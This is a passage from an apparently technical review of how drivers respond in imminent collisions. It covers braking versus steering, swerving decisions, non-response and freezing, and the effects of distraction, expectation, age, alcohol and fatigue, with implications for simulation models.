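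The 4.1-second threshold is weak evidence. It comes from one tree out of 500, and other branches of the same tree predict steering when the TTC is extremely short. The forest's reported accuracy is 96 per cent, but a program that always answered "brake" would be right in 89 per cent of the recordings. The 96 per cent figure is also probably too high. To balance the data, the researchers copied the rare steering events until they had 232. The published percentages fit a test set of 145 events, at least 70 of which involved steering, although the recordings contain only 31 such events. This suggests that the forest was tested partly on copies of events it had been trained on.

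The large number of drivers who only braked is better evidence, but it is also biased. A search for near-crashes that relies on signs such as hard braking can miss drivers who changed lanes early and smoothly. Sarkar and colleagues also counted a driver as steering only if the car entered another lane, which leaves out swerves within the lane.

### Why braking suits low speeds and steering high speeds

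Part of the disagreement may be a matter of physics. Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg showed in 2014 that whether braking or steering can still work at a given TTC depends strongly on speed. The latest moment at which each will work against a stationary obstacle is roughly:

latest TTC for braking = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

latest TTC for steering = √(2 × sideways distance ÷ sideways acceleration)

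Only the first formula contains the car's speed, because moving three metres to the side takes the same time at any speed. With the limits that Johnson and colleagues use for the participant's car, 8 metres per second squared for braking and 6 for steering, a three-metre sidestep takes one second. At 30 km/h a driver can brake as late as 0.5 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to steer. The latest times for braking and steering are equal at about 58 km/h. At 100 km/h the driver has to brake at least 1.7 seconds before impact but can still steer at 1.0 seconds.

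These figures leave out the driver's response time, the delay before the brakes or tyres reach full force, and the need to straighten up after the sidestep. Even so, they explain much of what happened to the drivers in Lechner and Malaterre's study. Stopping from 95 km/h requires a TTC of about 1.6 seconds. The drivers took about a second to reach the brake, so they needed about 2.6 seconds in total, and only the group with 2.8 seconds had that long. Two thirds of those who braked and crashed could have avoided the crash by braking only if they had started before the other car moved. But 57 per cent of all those who crashed could have avoided the car by swerving.

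In a rear-end conflict, the driver only has to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is moving steadily and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, full braking can prevent a collision until the TTC falls to about 0.6 seconds, even at motorway speeds. A TTC of two seconds is therefore too short to brake for a car that has stopped across the road, but ample for one that is only moving more slowly. Changing lanes on a busy road is also risky, and checking that it is safe takes time. Drivers may well be responding sensibly in both kinds of conflict, although none of these studies tested that directly. If that is right, a model that chooses between braking and steering from TTC alone will be wrong in one kind of conflict or the other.

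Drivers seem to know that they can still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to brake. In a French experiment that McGehee and colleagues describe, 12 people drove round a racing circuit towards an imaginary obstacle. They pressed a button at the last moment they thought they could brake for it, and again at the last moment they thought they could steer round it. They were closer to the obstacle when they pressed for steering. But many drivers do not act on this knowledge. In a 1987 track test, 77 drivers who knew that something might happen were travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a child-sized dummy shot into their path, too close for braking alone. Twenty-seven did not try to steer, and only two of those missed the dummy.

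McGehee and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have overestimated their brakes or been unsure what the dummy would do next. If they were unsure, their choice was not simply a misjudgement of what the car could do, because braking helps a little whichever way the obstacle goes, whereas a swerve can take the car straight into it.

### The dispute over "irrational" swerving

Drivers in these experiments often steered in the direction the hazard was already moving and crashed. For example, they steered towards the kerb when an oncoming car was drifting that way. Weber and colleagues called this "swerving into danger", and others have called it irrational. Li and colleagues proposed that drivers under pressure fall back on an automatic rule of thumb instead of considering all the options.

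Li and colleagues staged a head-on conflict in which an oncoming car started from a standstill and drove right across the participant's lane. About half the drivers only braked, and most of them crashed. Another 16 per cent braked and steered towards the kerb, the direction the car was going, and typically crashed too. The 33 per cent who braked and steered towards the centre of the road all escaped. These drivers began steering after 3.38 seconds on average, compared with 1.41 seconds for those who steered towards the kerb. The later drivers may have done better because by then they could see that the car was going all the way across.

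Johnson and colleagues reply that this judgement reflects hindsight bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person could have known at the time. The experimenters had programmed the other car to keep going, so steering away from its direction of travel was bound to be right. On Johnson and colleagues' medium path, the three drivers who escaped by steering towards the centre would probably have crashed if the other car had turned back, and several of those who crashed would have escaped.

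Lechner and Malaterre worked through a similar case in 1991. In their experiment, the crossing car stopped in the participant's lane. They calculated what would have happened if it had kept accelerating across the junction and every driver had reacted in the same way. Sixteen drivers who had braked and crashed would have missed it, while three who had avoided it by swerving in front would have had a light collision. The share of drivers who avoided a collision would have risen from 20 to 47 per cent.

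Johnson and Engström work for Waymo, which has an interest in the argument because its own vehicles are judged this way after every crash. The argument still holds, and Lechner and Malaterre made the same point long before there were robotaxis. It also applies to older crash research. In the 1980s, a French team examined 72 crashes at the roadside and concluded that in 31 of them one of the drivers could have avoided the crash, usually by steering without braking. The investigators reached that conclusion knowing where the other vehicle ended up, which the drivers could not have known when they had to act.

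The reply establishes less about what drivers are thinking. It shows that steering towards the kerb can be a reasonable bet, but a driver who did so purely out of habit would behave the same way. On the steep path, nearly all the drivers steered towards the centre and only about a fifth steered towards the kerb at all, which is some evidence against a strong habit. On the medium path, however, the early steering towards the kerb is what a habit would produce, and Johnson and colleagues accept that habit may explain it. They also suggest that an early move to the kerb may signal to the other driver that there is room to turn back.

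Whether it is wise to bet that a drifting car will return to its own side depends on how often such cars do so in real traffic. Simulator experiments cannot measure this, because the experimenters decide what the car does. Recordings of near-crashes could be used to estimate it, though they would miss drifts that ended before anyone had to react. This frequency matters for counterfactual simulation, which normally replays the other vehicle along its recorded path. A model driver that chooses the one manoeuvre that works on that path may have done so by luck, and a designer who tunes the model to choose it gives it knowledge that no driver had.

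### How drivers steer

A car that has moved three metres sideways in one second, as in the calculation above, is still moving sideways at 6 metres per second. The driver has to turn the wheel back to stop that movement, then the other way again to straighten up, and can misjudge any of the turns in the swerve.

The most detailed measurements come from two US government studies of antilock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. When these brakes became common, cars that had them saw a 24 per cent fall in fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but a 28 per cent rise in fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. One theory was that people had always steered too far in an emergency. With locked wheels this made little difference because the car slid straight on, but with antilock brakes the car would turn and leave the road.

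McGehee and colleagues tested the theory in the Iowa Driving Simulator with 120 drivers, 80 of whom had antilock brakes. At a rural junction, a car pulled out from the right and stopped 1.8 metres into the lane, which left just enough room to pass without crossing the centre line. All 120 drivers both braked and steered, and 79 per cent braked first. On average, they lifted off the accelerator 0.97 seconds after the other car moved, braked at 1.14 seconds and steered at 1.65 seconds.

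The drivers had either 2.5 or 3.0 seconds, and the extra half-second cut the share who crashed from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. Drivers with less time braked slightly later but steered 0.24 seconds sooner, which fits the other crossing experiments. The speed limit, either 45 or 55 mph (72 or 89 km/h), made no significant difference to how they braked or steered. By the formula above, the last chance to brake comes about 0.3 seconds earlier at the higher speed, but drivers did not noticeably allow for this.

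Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, staged the same event on a test track, with 192 drivers on dry asphalt and 53 on a wet surface. Participants passed real cars waiting at the junction on three laps. Before the fourth, staff replaced the cars with foam copies, and a hidden vehicle towed one of these into the participant's lane. Again almost everyone both braked and steered, 94 per cent on the dry track and 98 per cent on the wet one, but the drivers split about evenly between braking first and steering first. Judged by the track results, a simulation that copied the order of actions from the Iowa study would have too many drivers who brake before they steer.

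The track test also has a weakness, because nearly half the participants on the dry surface said afterwards that they had realised the car was fake. Most of them were still startled, and many said they did not want to hit it anyway.

Drivers in both studies often reversed their steering. In the simulator, 60 per cent first steered left, to pass in front of the other car, but 86 per cent were steering left when they reached it, so at least 31 of the 120 had reversed. On the track, 29 per cent of drivers reversed on the dry surface and 26 per cent on the wet one. A model in which drivers choose a manoeuvre once and carry it out will therefore misrepresent at least a quarter of the drivers in this conflict.

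In the simulator, drivers turned the wheel 148 degrees on average to get round the car, and one turned it 540 degrees. They turned it at an average of 514 degrees per second, and the fastest reached 1,416. On the track, the average was 262 degrees per second on the dry surface and 294 on the wet one. Mazzae and colleagues think drivers steered too much in the simulator because they could not feel the road, which is a good reason to be cautious about steering angles measured in simulators.

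Drivers with conventional brakes steered further than those with antilock brakes, the opposite of what the theory predicted. In the simulator, they turned the wheel 192 degrees on average, compared with 125 for drivers with antilock brakes. On the dry track, drivers whose wheels had locked steered further than those whose wheels had not. Drivers seem to keep turning the wheel when the car doesn't respond. If so, much of what looks like panic is a reaction to the loss of steering, and older data from cars without antilock brakes will exaggerate how violently people steer in modern ones.

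Few drivers ran completely off the road. In the simulator, eight did, four of the 80 with antilock brakes and four of the 40 without. On the track, two of 245 did, both with antilock brakes, but Mazzae and colleagues could not attribute either case to the brakes. These results are evidence against the theory that antilock brakes turn ordinary swerves into run-off-road crashes, but the numbers are too small to rule out an effect on rare events, and the track tests went no faster than 45 mph.

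Drivers who lose control when swerving tend to do so as they steer back. In a 1976 track experiment by Koppa and Hayes, every loss of control came during the recovery from a lane change or swerve. The three drivers who ran over the edge of the road in the oncoming-car experiment had also already got past the other car. A study that stops measuring once the driver has avoided the collision would count all of these as successes. The Iowa simulator made recovery easier than it often is, because the oncoming lane was empty and a driver who swung wide into it had nothing to hit.

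## Drivers who freeze or do nothing

Some drivers crash without braking or steering at all, but estimates of how many vary widely. Johnson and colleagues compare two crash studies. Kaplan and Prato (2012), in *Associating crash avoidance maneuvers with driver attributes*, found evasive action in 32 per cent of US crash records, while Riexinger, Sherony and Gabler (2019), using data from recorders in the cars, found it in 100 per cent. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, which is probably part of the explanation, but the two teams also seem to have counted different drivers.

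### Why the counts disagree

Kaplan and Prato used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2009. Each driver's record lists one of five responses: no avoidance manoeuvre, braking, steering, both, or something else. Police arrive after the crash, so they rely on road marks and on what people tell them. Cars with antilock brakes leave few marks. A driver recorded as making no avoidance manoeuvre may therefore have braked or steered without the police finding evidence of it.

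Kaplan and Prato left out drivers whose manoeuvre was unknown, but this doesn't correct for evasive action that the police missed. Suppose that 70 out of 100 drivers braked or steered before they crashed. The police find evidence of this for 20, write "none" for 40 and "unknown" for 40. A researcher who drops the unknowns will report that 20 drivers out of 60, or 33 per cent, took evasive action. *Braking News*, Kaplan and Prato's companion study of single-vehicle crashes, also found that most drivers failed to act, but it used the same database.

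Crash recorders store about five seconds of data from before the impact. *Residual Crashes and Injured Occupants with Lane Departure Prevention Systems* (Riexinger, 2021) describes the recorder data more fully. The data come from US crashes in which one car crossed the centre line and hit another, and only 27 cars recorded enough to show both braking and steering.

| Driver's response | Drivers who crossed the line | Drivers they hit |
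|---|---|---|
| Braked and steered | 3 | 11 |
| Braked only | 1 | 4 |
| Steered only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 17 |

The 100 per cent figure probably describes the 17 drivers in the last column. With so few drivers, the true share who do nothing could still be as high as 20 per cent. The drivers who crossed the line did much worse, and many of them were presumably in no state to respond. *Head on collisions* (Rysgaard, 2022) examined 28 serious head-on crashes and found inattention or distraction in more than half and fatigue in a third. Police records mix both kinds of driver.

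A larger group of recorders captured data on braking but not on steering. In this group, 20 per cent of the 95 drivers who were hit did not brake, and neither did just over half of the 61 who crossed the line. Some of them must have steered, so these figures overstate how many did nothing.

The number of drivers counted as doing nothing also depends on the thresholds used. Riexinger treated steering as evasive if the driver turned the wheel 17.5 degrees or the car rotated faster than 4 degrees per second. Johnson and colleagues required only a 5-degree turn of the wheel, so a driver who turned it 10 degrees would count as responding in their experiment but perhaps not in Riexinger's data. The rotation rule can also count ordinary cornering as evasive, because a car following a bend with a 300-metre radius at 80 km/h rotates slightly faster than 4 degrees per second. Some recorders take only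 one reading a second, so they can miss brief braking completely. Among the drivers who were hit and braked, the median braking time before impact was 0.6 seconds.

*Identification of evasive manoeuvres in traffic interactions and conflicts* (2022) presents a method for detecting evasive action without thresholds. It compares a road user's path with the paths of others who met no obstacle, and takes evasive action to start when the path no longer resembles any of the others. The method works well for road users who arrive unhindered but fails for those already adjusting to someone else, and conflicts are more frequent in the second group.

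Crash data overstate how often drivers fail to respond, because drivers who respond often avoid the crash. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a hazard. Twenty do nothing, and all of them crash. The other 980 brake, but 40 of them still crash. A third of the drivers in the crash records would then have done nothing, compared with 2 per cent of all the drivers.

In *Pre-impact braking in crashes*, Elsegood, Doecke and Ponte (2020) examined data recorders from 170 striking vehicles in South Australia and found that a third of the drivers never braked. The share was 12 per cent when an oncoming vehicle turned across the driver's path and 73 per cent when the driver hit a parked vehicle. Most drivers who notice a parked vehicle go round it, so the drivers who hit one are largely those who did not notice it. Only 14 of the 323 drivers studied by Markkula and colleagues failed to brake, but that sample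 was mostly near-crashes and left out drivers who never looked back at the road.

Records of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists have a similar bias. Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano point out in *Characterising vulnerable road user evasive manoeuvring in real-world crashes* that samples based on injuries or police reports miss collisions that the pedestrian or cyclist made less harmful by taking evasive action.

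### Trials in which drivers could do neither

In a simulator, researchers can see what every participant does, including those who avoid a crash. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) describes several trials run by TRL, a British transport research organisation. In one, 24 people each drove once along a motorway. After about 12 miles (20 km), the car ahead drifted off the road and hit the post holding up one end of an overhead sign gantry, and that end fell. Participants were 150 or 200 metres away. They had time to stop, but there was also room to drive under the fallen gantry.

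Nineteen drivers braked, and nine of them stopped before the gantry. Four steered without braking. Coley and colleagues counted a driver as steering only if the car moved at least a metre sideways. The remaining participant, driver 12, eased off the accelerator slightly, pressed it again and drove under the gantry, moving no more than half a metre sideways.

The rate of non-response in this trial is therefore 21 per cent if only braking counts as a response, 4 per cent if steering also counts, and arguably zero if slightly lifting the foot is enough. The 4 per cent is one person out of 24, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 21 per cent.

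In another TRL trial, men who thought they were testing fuels came round a bend and found an unlit black car standing at the kerb 203 metres ahead. All 26 reacted. Three steered without braking, one stopped without steering, and the other 22 did both. On average, they braked 3.5 seconds after the car came into view and steered after 5.1 seconds. They were probably this slow because a car that far away did not yet look like an emergency.

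Drivers who act early can be wrongly counted as doing nothing. In a third trial, pedestrians and cars emerged from side roads or a car ahead braked, and in 24 per cent of the events the participant was already braking before the official start of the hazard. Coley and colleagues excluded those events, but a computer program searching only for braking that began after the start would have found no response. The same error could have occurred in the oncoming-car experiment, where ten of the 64 drivers did not lift off the accelerator during the period that Johnson and colleagues measured. Nine had already lifted off, and the tenth was pressing both pedals.

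Drivers failed to respond more often in an earlier simulator study, reviewed by Coley and colleagues, in which another car drove through a red light. A third of the drivers aged 65 to 83 did not lift off the accelerator, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 19 to 22. The drivers who did not lift off may have steered instead.

### Five things that look alike

Driver 12 may have correctly judged that there was room to pass. But a driver who never noticed the gantry, or who froze, could have produced much the same pedal and steering record. At least five causes can lead to such a record, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

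| What happened | Where the eyes were | What the hands and feet did |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the hazard | Elsewhere, or closed | Carried on as before |
| Saw it too late | Reached the hazard just before impact | Began to move, or had no time to |
| Still deciding | On the hazard | Often lifted off the accelerator, perhaps with small steering movements |
| Saw no need to act | On the hazard | Carried on, on a course that seemed safe |
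| Froze | On the hazard | Stayed rigid, on a course towards a collision |

Eye tracking separates the first two from the rest fairly well, although people can look at something without noticing it. TRL's simulator had an eye tracker that could identify which object a participant was looking at.

Drivers often see the hazard too late when a car leaves the road. In *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, Riexinger and Gabler (2018) applied typical reaction times to a lane departure warning. They calculated that between 23 and 71 per cent of the crashes they studied happened before a driver could have reacted and taken evasive action. Even a perfectly alert driver would have had no evasive action on record in those crashes.

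Indecision is common when the other vehicle's path is unclear, as in the oncoming-car experiment. TRL's *Who is on the wrong side of the road* also attributes slow responses to oncoming cars in simulators to indecision. If the cars meet before the driver has decided, the record shows no braking or steering. An early lift off the accelerator would show that the driver had noticed something, so it is useful to record that pedal as well as the brake.

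Judging that no action is needed is probably the most common of the five outside crash data. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, put 35 young drivers through six simulated hazards. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind trees, 94 per cent braked, but only 46 per cent braked when a car signalled and then moved into their lane. Drivers who did not brake for the car averaged 46 km/h, compared with 59 km/h for those who did, so many of them probably had no need to. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the first group's speed when the hazard began and the second group's when they braked.

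Some researchers assume that drivers who do not react have chosen not to. In *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, Baran, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) had an observer note whether truck drivers in a simulator reacted to hazards such as a deer beside the road. They regarded maintaining speed as a sign of risk-taking, and drivers who reported more traffic violations did adjust their speed less. "No reaction" in that study therefore means something very different from "no avoidance manoeuvre" in a police record, and it would make no sense to pool them.

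### What freezing means

People often say that a driver "froze" when they mean only that the driver did nothing. In psychology and neuroscience, freezing is a brief defensive state in which an animal or person under threat goes still, with tense muscles and a slowed heart. Rats freeze when they expect an electric shock. Freezing depends on a brain circuit that links the amygdala, which helps detect threats, to the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain. The slowed heart helps distinguish freezing from fight or flight, in which the heart speeds up.

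The psychologist Karin Roelofs and colleagues measured freezing in people by having them stand on a platform that recorded how much they swayed. When participants looked at angry faces, they swayed less and their hearts slowed. Many researchers think that freezing helps an animal take in information and prepare to act, so it often ends in movement. Even a short freeze can be dangerous in a car, because a driver travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in one second.

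Almost none of this work took place in cars. The participants usually had little to do except stand or sit still, whereas a driver is already holding a wheel and pressing a pedal. Nobody has established what freezing looks like in a driver. A frozen driver might grip the wheel rigidly and keep pressing steadily on the accelerator, which a sensor could detect if it recorded force as well as position.

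Heart rate would be harder to use. At 75 beats a minute, the heart beats only two or three times in a two-second emergency, and it also slows when a person pays attention to something new. Muscle sensors would respond faster, but tense muscles alone do not prove that a driver has frozen, because drivers also tense their muscles when bracing for impact.

Investigators for the US National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey attended more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They could list "panic/freezing" as the critical reason for a crash, meaning whatever made it imminent, and did so for well under 1 per cent of the drivers to whom they assigned the critical reason. This is weak evidence that freezing is rare, because the investigators had no physiological data and the code would not include a driver who froze after somebody else pulled out.

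### Non-response in a model

Anyone who simulates drivers has to decide how to represent those who never act. One option is to give them a very long response time, so that a single distribution covers everybody. The other is to give each driver a probability, p, of not responding at all, and to draw a response time only for those who do respond. The share of drivers who have not acted after t seconds is then:

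share who have not acted = p + (1 − p) × S(t)

Among drivers who eventually respond, S(t) is the share who have not yet acted after t seconds. S(t) shrinks towards zero over time, but the share of all drivers who have not acted never falls below p, the share who never respond.

The two options can agree closely at one moment and differ greatly at another. In an invented example, the typical driver who responds takes 1.5 seconds under both models, and both leave 5 per cent of drivers without a response after four seconds. In the first model, 5 per cent of drivers never respond and the rest vary only moderately. In the second, everybody responds eventually, and the distribution has a tail long enough to put 5 per cent of drivers beyond four seconds. (Both use a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched on the slow side, with a spread of 0.3 in the first model and 0.6 in the second.)

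| Time available | Not yet acted, if 5% never respond | Not yet acted, if everybody responds eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 21% | 31% |
| 4 seconds | 5% | 5% |
| 8 seconds | 5% | 0.25% |

Comparing the models only in four-second conflicts would show no difference. But if some drivers really never respond, the second model predicts too many failures to respond in sudden conflicts and only a twentieth of the true number in slow ones. It also predicts that giving drivers eight seconds instead of four would prevent nearly all of these failures, when it would prevent none. The remaining crashes in the model will tend to be too mild, because a very late responder may still brake a little before impact.

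For these reasons, the model needs a separate probability of non-response, p. But p should not include every driver with no recorded response. Drivers who glance away and then look back belong in the timing part of the model, because most of them brake soon after seeing the hazard. Drivers who are still deciding belong there too, because an evidence accumulation model already produces late responses, or none if the conflict ends first. A freeze that ends before the conflict does should also be modelled as a delay.

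Drivers who saw no need to act should not count as failures. A simulation that treated the slower drivers in Wei and colleagues' experiment as non-responders could make them drive into hazards they would have braked for if necessary. The parameter p should then cover only drivers who are asleep or ill, never notice the hazard, or stay frozen until impact, and people who watch an automated system drive into trouble without stepping in.

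A single value of p will not suit every conflict either, because the share of drivers who never braked ranged from 12 to 73 per cent across crash types in Elsegood and colleagues' data. Those percentages cannot be used directly in a simulation, because they describe only drivers who crashed. Trials do not have that bias, but they are too small to measure rare failures. TRL's gantry trial had 24 participants, whereas researchers would need about 300, all of whom responded, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one driver in 100 does nothing in a particular conflict.

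## Why drivers differ: attention, expectation, age and impairment

Drivers facing the same hazard respond at very different times, partly because of lasting differences such as age and partly because of their state at that moment, such as whether they are looking at the road.

### Eyes off the road

A driver who looks away can no longer judge closing speed well and doesn't see a hazard that starts during the glance. How much this matters depends on how fast the hazard develops. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) compared rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings with closely matched stretches of ordinary driving. Texting multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.6, though the confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 14.5. Where drivers were looking predicted the risk much better than what they were doing. The best single measure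 was the share of time their eyes were off the road between three seconds and one second before the crash or closest approach.

Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the vehicle ahead began to close, and looked back when a collision was unavoidable. The analysis calls this a "perfect mismatch" between the length of the glance and the speed at which the situation changed. Most drivers did not look away while the gap was already closing.

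How long a driver can look away without crashing depends on how hard the car ahead brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, 25 metres apart, and the one ahead starts to brake just as the driver behind looks away. The driver behind brakes at 8 metres per second squared, 0.4 seconds after looking back, which is about the average delay that Markkula and colleagues found. If the car ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the driver can look away for 2.8 seconds without hitting it. If it brakes at 6, the limit is 1.1 seconds.

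In most of the crashes that the National Academies analysed, the driver's glance away from the road lasted less than two seconds. US guidelines for in-car devices recommend that the average glance stay under two seconds, and *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) found that drivers asking Google's Gemini Live single questions averaged only 0.70 seconds per glance. An assistant can therefore meet the guideline easily and still draw the driver's eyes from the road at the wrong moment. A long glance is riskier than a short one, but short glances feature in most crashes partly because drivers make many more of them.

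In a simulator study for her doctoral thesis, *Computational driver behavior models for vehicle safety applications*, Svärd (2023) found that drivers braked later and missed more events the further their gaze was from the road ahead. A model that only distinguishes between eyes on and off the road will assign the same danger to a glance at the mirror as to a glance at a phone in the driver's lap.

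### A busy mind

Drivers can look at the road while thinking about something else. D'Addario (2014), in *Perception-Response Time to Emergency Roadway Hazards and the Effect of Cognitive Distraction*, tested the effect of this in a simulator by having half the participants repeat spoken digits one digit behind the recording. Each participant met three hazards, and D'Addario measured the time from when the hazard began to move until the driver's foot touched the brake.

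| Hazard | Average without the digit task | Average with the digit task |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns left across the driver's path | 2.02 s | 2.26 s |
| Pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked vehicle | 1.03 s | 1.04 s |
| Car pulls out from the right | 1.32 s | 1.69 s |

Across all three, the task delayed braking by 0.26 seconds after allowing for speed. The delay seems to vary with the hazard, but each average comes from only 7 to 12 drivers, and a statistical test gave no good evidence of a real difference.

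Eye tracking showed that the delay came at different stages for different hazards. Drivers doing the task looked at the turning car about as soon as the others did, but then took 0.32 seconds longer to lift off the accelerator. They took nearly 0.3 seconds longer to look at the other two hazards, a difference of borderline significance. The slowest responses are more worrying than the average. The slowest response to the turning car took 2.43 seconds without the task and 3.62 seconds with it.

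Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström (2010), in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking*, found a smaller delay when a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. A mental task made drivers lift off the accelerator 0.18 seconds later. Some other experiments in which a vehicle braked unexpectedly found no delay. One explanation is that mental load slows responses that need thought, such as working out what a turning car will do, but not automatic ones, such as braking when a vehicle looms. This fits the small delays for braking vehicles but does not explain why D'Addario's drivers were slow to look at the car from the right.

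In the SHRP2 recordings of real driving, talking on a phone cut the odds of a rear-end crash or near-crash to about a tenth, and none of the drivers who crashed was talking on one. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 0.01 to 0.7. The National Academies suggest that people on the phone still look away from the road ahead, but mostly at mirrors and side windows, and that talking keeps them from texting. If so, a model that only adds 0.2 seconds to the response time of every driver on the phone would predict more rear-end crashes, whereas the recordings show fewer. The result may not hold at junctions, where drivers have to notice signals and plan.

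### Expectation

Green considered expectation the most important influence on braking times. It is also the hardest to study, because a surprise works only once.

Benderius, Markkula and colleagues (2013), in *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, tested the same 24 truck drivers in a simulator, first when they did not expect an emergency and then when they did. A car overtook the truck, cut in and braked hard on a slippery road, so that the truck could not avoid a collision by braking alone. After the first event, the researchers told the drivers what would happen and repeated it six more times, mixed at random with eight harmless versions.

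| | First, unexpected event | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 24 | 143 |
| Driver did not steer | 8 | 2 |
| Driver steered but collided | 7 | 53 |
| Driver avoided the car | 9 | 88 |

A third of the drivers did not steer when surprised, but almost all drivers steered in the repeats. A model fitted only to the repeats would include almost no drivers who fail to steer.

Practice removes most of the ways drivers can differ. The first time they face an emergency, they are looking in different places, have different ideas of what the other car will do, and may not have thought of steering. After practice, they all know where to look and have an action ready, so they differ mostly in how fast they move their hands and feet, which varies much less.

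When drivers know exactly what to do, their response times vary very little. Irwin, Shum and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Simulated Driving Performance*, told 27 people to brake as quickly as possible whenever a stop sign appeared on the screen. On the first drive, their response times averaged 0.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. For D'Addario's surprise hazards without the digit task, the standard deviations were 0.24 to 0.54 seconds. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each person's figure in the stop-sign experiment is an average of five responses, which evens out unusually slow ones.

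No single correction factor can be used to estimate surprised responses from practised ones, because the effect of practice differs between hazards. When D'Addario's participants met the turning car for a second time without the digit task, they looked at it 0.47 seconds sooner. They then watched it for 0.43 seconds longer before lifting off, and braked no sooner. With the pedestrian, they braked 0.29 seconds sooner.

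Practice can also make a safety system look better than it is. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, found that a collision warning made no difference the first time a vehicle ahead braked sharply but a large difference when the event was repeated. They think drivers had learned to respond directly to the warning instead of to the vehicle. A simulation built on the repeated trials would overestimate how many crashes the warning prevents on the road.

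### Age and experience

People's reactions slow with age in laboratory tests, but the effect is hard to find in emergency braking. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, the trial that surprised people in their own cars, found an average reaction time of about 1.5 seconds in every age group, although most of the fastest responses came from younger drivers. Brown (2012) compared younger and older adults in simple and complex situations. Both groups took longer in complex situations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, though this does not rule out a real difference.

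Age may matter more for the worst responses than for the average one. In the red-light experiment that Coley and colleagues reviewed, the oldest drivers were the most likely to keep their foot on the accelerator. The National Academies also list being 16 or 17, or 76 and over, among the factors that may influence rear-end crash risk. The causes probably differ between the two age groups, as older people tend to take in complicated scenes more slowly, while new drivers have had little time to learn what other cars are likely to do.

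Experience may also affect how hard people brake. The master's thesis *Drivers' response in an intersection scenario during manual and automated driving* (Floreano and Niro, 2018) studied simulator drivers when a car turned into their path at a T-junction. Hard braking was correlated with age and with experience of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Age and experience tend to go together, so these correlations do not show which one matters.

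### Alcohol and fatigue

Alcohol slows perception and decisions, and it affects response time much more than age does. *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator* (Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová, 2022) cites an experiment in which drivers approaching a pedestrian crossing took 36 per cent longer to react at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.03 per cent, 53 per cent longer at 0.05 and 94 per cent longer at 0.08. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second when sober would travel another 21 metres before reacting at 0.08 per cent.

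Practice could easily have hidden such an effect in their own experiment. Thirty young drivers met an animal that ran out from behind a tree, and then a second obstacle that they expected. Ten of them then each drank 200 millilitres of 35 per cent spirits, regardless of body weight, and drove the same scene twice more. By then they knew about the animal, so any slowing from the alcohol was mixed with the benefit of practice. Without a sober group that repeated the scene as often, the two effects cannot be separated.

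Laboratory studies of sleep loss find that tired people respond almost normally much of the time but occasionally respond very late or not at all. Fatigue therefore affects the average response time less than the tail of the distribution. A 1997 experiment by Dawson and Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent. Because the task was not driving, the comparison is only a rough guide to how tired people drive.

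Fatigue was rare in the rear-end events that the National Academies analysed, but common in the serious head-on crashes that Rysgaard examined. A distribution of driver states taken from one kind of conflict will therefore not suit another.

### Why the effects do not simply add up

The delays from different factors can sometimes be measured separately and added together. For example, Engström and colleagues found that mental load delayed drivers by about the same amount whether or not they had met the emergency before.

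Adding the length of a glance to a driver's usual reaction time gives the wrong braking time, because a driver who notices late faces a more urgent conflict and responds to that urgency. Suppose a driver watching the road takes 1.2 seconds to brake for the vehicle ahead, and another looks away for the first 1.5 seconds. Addition predicts that the second driver will brake after 2.7 seconds. But if the second driver brakes 0.4 seconds after looking back, as in the earlier calculation, the total is only 1.9 seconds. The second driver may also brake harder, or may have to steer because there is no time left to stop.

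The same delay uses up more of the gap the later the driver would otherwise have braked. If two vehicles are travelling at the same speed and the one ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap in metres shrinks by three times the square of the time in seconds until the following driver brakes. A quarter-second delay shrinks the gap by a further 1.7 metres for a driver who would otherwise have braked after one second, and by 3.2 metres for a driver who would have braked after two.

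Some of these factors also tend to occur together, while others tend not to. People who drive drunk often do so late at night, when they are also tired. But drivers mostly look away when nothing seems to be happening. A simulation that draws alcohol, fatigue and glances independently will produce too few tired drunk drivers and too many drivers who look down just as they close on a queue.

### How much of the variation belongs to the person

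Statisticians separate lasting differences from momentary ones by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = variance between the drivers' averages + average variance within drivers

In an invented example, three drivers each respond to two comparable emergencies.

| Driver | First response | Second response | Average | Variance within driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
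| A | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 0.04 |
| B | 1.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.6 s | 0.09 |
| C | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | 2.0 s | 0.36 |

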